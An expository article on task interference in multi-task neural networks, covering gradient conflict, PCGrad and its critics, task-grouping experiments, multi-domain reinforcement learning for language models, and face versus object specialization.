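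Instructions may also help a network find the parts a task requires. *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* describes recurrent networks trained on 50 related tasks. In one task, the network must respond in the direction of the stimulus with the higher contrast, and in another, in the direction of the one with the lower contrast. The words "higher" and "lower" make the relation between these tasks explicit, whereas the network would have to learn that relation if each task were identified by an unrelated code.

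## Why do tasks interfere in a shared network, and does that mean they need different features?

Driscoll's networks learned a new task quickly when earlier tasks had already given them the parts it needed. But a network can also do a task worse because it learned other tasks with it or before it, which researchers call negative transfer. The tasks may need different features, which would count against the sharing claim, but they can also interfere even if the same features would suit both.

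### Worse than what?

Whether a network shows negative transfer depends on the baseline. The fairest baseline is the same task trained alone, with equal data and computation. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained networks on every combination of five visual tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges. They used about four million pictures from scans of about 600 buildings. The table gives the average change in performance for the smaller of their two network designs.

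| Tasks in one network | Compared with a full-size network for each task | Compared with separate networks of the same total size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.56% | −1.15% |
| 3 | −7.23% | +4.23% |
| 4 | −10.69% | +4.86% |
| 5 | −19.00% | +0.34% |

In the middle column, the five separate networks together get five times as much computation as the shared network, and the shared network does much worse. In the last column, each separate network gets only a fifth as much computation as before, and the shared network does slightly better. The last column is the better test of whether the tasks are incompatible, because a shared network could do worse than five full-size ones just because it has less capacity for each task. The middle column may still matter more to a company that can afford five networks.

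### When gradients conflict

When two tasks share parameters, their gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict if the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

cos φ = g₁·g₂ / (|g₁|·|g₂|) < 0

Suppose two tasks share only two parameters, with gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1.2, 1.6). Lowering the first parameter would help task 1 and harm task 2. The cosine between the gradients is −1.2 / (1 × 2) = −0.6, so they conflict.

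The obvious way to train on both tasks is to add their gradients, which gives (−0.2, 1.6), and subtract η times the sum from the parameters, where η is a small positive number. Each task's loss, or measure of error, then changes by about −η times the dot product of its gradient with the sum. For task 1 the dot product is −0.2, so its loss rises by about 0.2η.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

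g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²)·g₂ = (0.64, 0.48)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂·g₁ / |g₁|²)·g₁ = (0, 1.6)

The new sum is (0.64, 2.08), and a small step against it lowers both losses.

| Update | Change in task 1's loss | Change in task 2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.2η | −2.8η |
| PCGrad | −0.64η | −2.56η |

PCGrad's step also lowers the total loss more, but only because it is longer. If the steps were the same length, the plain sum would lower it about 10% more. In this example, PCGrad gives task 1 more weight. Its new sum equals 2.2g₁ + 1.3g₂, which is the same step you would get by multiplying the two losses by 2.2 and 1.3 before adding them.

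Tasks can be compatible even when their gradients conflict. The losses (x + y − 2)² and (x − 2y + 1)² are both zero when x and y are 1, so one setting of the parameters solves both tasks. Yet at (2, 1) the gradients are (2, 2) and (2, −4), which conflict because their dot product is −4. If we ignore the conflict and subtract 0.1 times the sum of the gradients, we reach (1.6, 1.2), where the losses have fallen from 1 each to 0.64 and 0.04. More such steps lead to (1, 1).

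Gradient agreement also doesn't establish that two tasks are compatible. The losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)² can never both be zero, yet at x = 3 both gradients are positive and so agree completely. They conflict only when x is between −1 and 1. The cosine between gradients depends on the network's current parameters, so it doesn't establish whether training could reach parameters that work for both tasks.

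### Four possible causes

Tasks can interfere because the network has too little capacity. Suppose a network has to squeeze everything it learns about an object into one number, and then estimate both weight and value from that number. If weight and value are unrelated and vary equally, the best it can do is a mixture such as

h = cos θ · weight + sin θ · value

The number then leaves out a share sin²θ of the variation in weight and cos²θ of the variation in value. The two shares always add to 1, so any improvement in one estimate makes the other worse by the same amount. With two numbers, the network could estimate both perfectly. These tasks need different features, but they interfere only because the network has just one number for both.

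The cause may instead be optimization, where a good solution exists but training fails to reach it. In the example with a perfect solution at (1, 1), subtracting 0.4 times the sum instead of 0.1 leads to (0.4, 1.8), where the second loss rises from 1 to 4.84. The gradient was correct at the starting point, but the step was too long for the curve of the loss. A shorter step would solve the problem without changing the features.

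Problems can also arise when one task has far more examples than the other. Training may neglect the smaller task, or repeat its few examples so often that the network memorizes them.

Finally, tasks may need different features in a stronger sense, because one benefits from discarding information the other needs. The slant of the handwriting in a letter helps identify the writer, but someone reading the words should ignore it. If a network keeps the slant, its readout for words may learn to rely on a coincidence. For example, it may associate a left slant with boats because the only writer who slants to the left often mentions them. Training on more letters from more writers would help the readout learn to ignore the slant.

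We expect these causes to produce different results in three tests: making the network larger, giving each task its own later layers, and freezing the features learned for one task and fitting a new readout for the other.

| Cause | Larger network | Separate later layers | One task's frozen features used for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Interference shrinks | Helps if it adds room | May do badly, since one task can fill a small network |
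| Optimization | Interference may remain until someone improves the training | Helps, since the gradients no longer meet there | Do well if the same features suit both |
| Unequal data | Interference may remain, or the network may memorize more | Protects the small task but reduces the help it gets from the large one | Do well from large task to small, worse in reverse |
| Different features | Interference shrinks but may not vanish if examples are few | Helps even at the same total size | Do badly both ways, even with plenty of room and data |

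No single test is decisive. For example, larger networks are often easier to train, so an improvement with size could come from better optimization or from extra capacity.

### Which tasks help each other?

Standley and colleagues' results include versions of two of these tests. They repeated their experiment with a larger network that used nearly three times as much computation. At both sizes, they paired each task with each of the other four and compared its performance with that of a half-size network trained on that task alone. The average effect across the twenty comparisons rose from −1.15% in the smaller network to +13.54% in the larger one.

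This is weaker evidence than it seems that the smaller networks were short of capacity, because the number of tasks that benefited rose only from 11 to 12 out of 20, and the median effect stayed at about 1.4%. Most of the rise in the average came from a few very large gains. The largest was an 89% improvement in finding keypoints (distinctive spots in a picture) when the network also learned which way each surface faced. The researchers did not tune the training settings, so gains of that size may mean that some of the single-task networks had trained badly.

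The effects in the larger networks were also almost uncorrelated with those in the smaller ones (.08). If tasks interfered mainly because they needed different features, we would expect roughly the same pairs to interfere in both.

Standley and colleagues took their scores for frozen features from the Taskonomy project, which measured how well features learned for one task worked for another. Depth and surface direction had the highest score, but learning them together in the smaller network made performance 0.54% worse on average. Surface direction and edges gained the most from joint training but had the second-lowest score. Across four versions of the experiment, the correlation between the frozen-feature score and the gain from joint training ranged from −.12 to −.24. Each version had only about ten pairs of tasks, so any one of them could have missed a moderate positive correlation,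 but four negative results make a strong positive correlation unlikely.

The effects were often one-sided, too. Learning about surfaces improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases, while performance on the surface task tended to get worse. So it can help to train a network on a task even if its output for that task is never used. When Standley and colleagues searched for the best way to group the tasks, with enough computation for five full-size networks, the best grouping trained three of the networks on three tasks each but used every network for only one task.

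With only 5% of the data, the average benefit of joint training in the larger networks fell from 13.54% to 2.6%, and most tasks did worse when trained with another task than alone. The opposite might have been expected, since each task adds information about the same pictures, which should help most when examples are scarce. Standley and colleagues concluded that the only reliable way to find out which tasks belong together is to test them with the network and data one plans to use.

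### Adjusting the gradients

Some researchers looked for compatible tasks, while others tried to make any tasks compatible by changing how the network learns. Some methods change how much each task counts during training. GradNorm, for instance, balances the sizes of the tasks' gradients. PCGrad and related methods change the gradients' directions.

Yu and colleagues wrote that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own." They attributed the harm to a combination of conflict, one gradient that is much larger than the other, and a sharply curved loss. Under those conditions, a step can help the task with the larger gradient less than expected and harm the other task more than expected. They reported that PCGrad raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on a set of reinforcement learning tasks.

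If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad removes both and training stops, although Yu and colleagues note that random variation between batches of examples makes this unlikely. With more than two tasks, the result also depends on the order of the projections, and PCGrad works best with a random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, cites this as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

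Two studies in 2022 questioned whether methods such as PCGrad work better than simply adding up the losses. In one of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared PCGrad and several other methods with this simple approach. They trained the simple method with the techniques normally used for single-task networks, including regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. None of the special methods consistently did better, whether the tasks involved overlapping digits, street scenes, 40 attributes of faces or up to 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm.

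The robot tasks came from the same family as those on which PCGrad had done well. Kurin and colleagues think the simple method had looked weak in the earlier comparison because nobody had put the rewards of different tasks on a common scale. The special methods were also slower, and on the 40 face attributes PCGrad took about 35 times as long as adding the losses.

When Kurin and colleagues removed the regularization from the experiment on faces, the simple method rapidly drove the training loss of every task towards its lowest possible value. So the network had room to fit the training examples for all 40 tasks, and any conflicts between gradients did not prevent this. But it did less well on new faces. Kurin and colleagues suggest that PCGrad and similar methods had helped partly by acting as regularizers. They also prove that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the losses, as with the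 weights 2.2 and 1.3 in the earlier example, and that the weights are partly random when there are more than two tasks.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion about translation. They trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. This produced a trade-off curve, from better French to better Chinese. PCGrad, GradNorm and the other multi-task optimization methods all gave results on the same curve, so a researcher could match any of them by choosing the right mixture of examples.

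Xin and colleagues also show how a useless method can appear to work. Researchers often try only three learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and keep the best. Trying a different three changed the results six to seven times as much as training again with new random parameters. A new method could therefore beat an old one just because its three learning rates happened to suit it.

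Making the network deeper did move the whole curve, improving translation into both languages at every mixture. But a larger network would probably also do better when trained on French alone, so the new curve does not show how much of the improvement came from less interference. To measure that, the researchers would need to compare each shared network with single-language networks of the same size.

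The data mattered most when the languages were French and Romanian, with about 41 million French examples and 610,000 Romanian ones. A mixture of about 30% Romanian gave the best results on new sentences in both languages. The special methods weighted the languages almost equally and did significantly worse. At equal weights, the network sees each Romanian example 67 times as often as each French one, compared with 29 times at the best mixture, so it has more opportunity to memorize the Romanian. The problem was unequal data, and the remedy was a better mixture, not different features for Romanian. These translation networks had at most 187 million parameters, so the best mixture and the amount of interference could be quite different in current language models, which are far larger.

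### Language models that train in several domains

The argument about gradients has come up again in reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the tokens (pieces of text) in answers that scored well. To get one model that is good at mathematics, programming and conversation, developers can either train it on a mixture of these domains or train a specialist for each and merge the specialists' parameters.

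Researchers disagree about how much the domains interfere. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little interference among domains such as mathematics, coding, science and instruction following, and finds that the reasoning-heavy ones help each other. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a four-billion-parameter model did clearly worse at mathematics, chat and instruction following after mixed training than after training on each domain alone. The gap for code was smaller.

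If four domains share each batch equally, the network is trained on only a quarter as many examples of each domain per step as it would be if trained on that domain alone. Part of a gap between mixed and separate training could therefore come from having fewer examples, even if the domains don't interfere with each other.

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies the idea behind PCGrad to individual parts of a language model. Gradients for chat and mathematics conflicted often in some parts and hardly at all in others, so the method projects them only where they conflict. This could help show which layers to split, but a conflict in one part of a model may be temporary, like the conflict at (2, 1).

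Lin and colleagues provide evidence that such conflicts are a poor guide to harm. In nine of 16 controlled runs, the gradients of two domains agreed, but some of those runs still led to substantial damage. The researchers looked instead at pairs of consecutive updates. If one update lowers the log-probability of a token by 0.3 and the next raises it by 0.2, the second has undone two-thirds of the first. They measure such reversals with

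B = (1/N) · Σ (fall in the first update) × (rise in the second)

where the sum covers the tokens that fell and then rose, and N is the number of tokens examined. This measure had a correlation of .40 with later damage, compared with −.19 and −.22 for two measures based on gradients at a single point. The 95% interval for the .40 ran from .05 to .69, so the relation could be quite weak.

Lin and colleagues used this idea to design a training method. It gives one domain the lead in each update and penalizes that domain's tokens for likely reversals. On a model with 30 billion parameters, its average score was 5.7% higher than that of modular gradient surgery, the strongest alternative they tested. But the score roughly halved when they either gave all the domains equal weight or chose the penalties at random. Such large drops are surprising for a method with such a modest advantage, and they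 suggest that the altered versions had become unstable. The method may succeed mainly by keeping training steady, in which case the interference was largely a problem of optimization.

Merging could help to test this. If a merged model did everything as well as the specialists, one set of parameters of that size would be enough for all the domains. Any interference in mixed training would then have to come from the training or the data, not from a lack of capacity. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares merging with mixed training at several model sizes, using the same specialists and data, which suits this test.

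*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compares four specialist models with a single model trained on code, then mathematics, then question answering and finally creative writing. At each stage, the researchers kept the version that did best in the current domain, so they would have discarded a version that had forgotten less code but wrote slightly worse stories, even if both skills could fit in the same model.

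### Faces and objects

Recognising faces and recognising objects make a good test case because they seem to need different features. The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces. In *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?*, Dobs, Kell and colleagues (2019) asked whether this separation is necessary for good performance. They trained one network to recognise 1,000 people and another of the same design to recognise 600 kinds of object. Each network had 300,000 training pictures, so unequal data is unlikely to explain the results.

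They then froze both networks and fitted new readouts for ten people and ten kinds of object that neither network had learned. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Features from | Accuracy on new faces | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on faces | 100% | 50% |
| Network trained on objects | 65% | 88% |

Each network's features worked much better for its own kind of picture. We would expect this if the tasks need different features, though both networks kept something useful for the other task. The readouts learned from only about nine examples of each person or kind of object, so more examples might have narrowed the gap.

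Needing different features is not enough to make two tasks interfere. Dobs and colleagues trained one network on both faces and objects, sharing every layer up to the final readouts, and it did almost as well as separate networks. It recognised 93.99% of faces, compared with 94.60% for the separate face network, and 55.37% of objects, compared with 57.22% for the separate object network. They also tried splitting the network at six earlier points, but even the best split could have improved performance very little. In a similar study of sound by Kell and colleagues, by contrast, recognising words and recognising kinds of music could share early layers without loss, but not late ones.

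So the tasks used different features but hardly interfered, presumably because the network had room for both sets. The 2019 study did not show whether the shared network had kept the two sets apart. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) reported that it had. A network trained on both tasks developed some units that mattered mainly for faces and others that mattered mainly for objects, although nobody had divided it in advance.

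Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, tested how much a network from that work depended on these units. For each task, they identified the 20% of units in the last convolutional layer, a late stage of visual processing, whose removal most harmed performance on that task. Switching off the face units cut accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%, and switching off the object units cut accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%. When they retrained the network on both tasks with the face units, or both sets of units, permanently switched off, its accuracy fully recovered.

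The network therefore needs no particular units for faces, but it may still need features specific to faces. During retraining, it could have developed those features in other units or learned to recognise faces with features that also serve for objects. Miao and Dobs could not tell which had happened because they did not identify the units that took over. But they found that the object units stayed about as important for objects as before, and inferred that the network had not reassigned them to faces.

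It is also unclear whether the separation comes from the tasks or from the pictures. A unit that detects eyebrows will matter mainly for faces because teapots do not have eyebrows, even if using it for teapots would do no harm. And the network trained only on faces had little exposure to teapots, whatever its goal. A better test would train two networks on the same photographs, one to name the person and the other to name what the person is holding. If their frozen features still differed as much, the difference would have to come from the goals.

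A network may benefit more from separating other pairs of tasks. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* cites work by Han and Sereno in which networks with separate pathways for what objects were and where they were had an advantage when a picture contained several objects. The problem is the same as with the slanted handwriting. A cup is still a cup when someone moves it across the table, so the "what" pathway can do better by ignoring position, which the "where" pathway has to report.

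Even when a network has separate features for different tasks, a new readout can use all of them. For example, a network with separate units for faces and objects could learn to pick out photographs of a grandmother holding a vase, although neither of its original tasks required it to combine the two. A network trained only on faces would be worse at detecting the vase.
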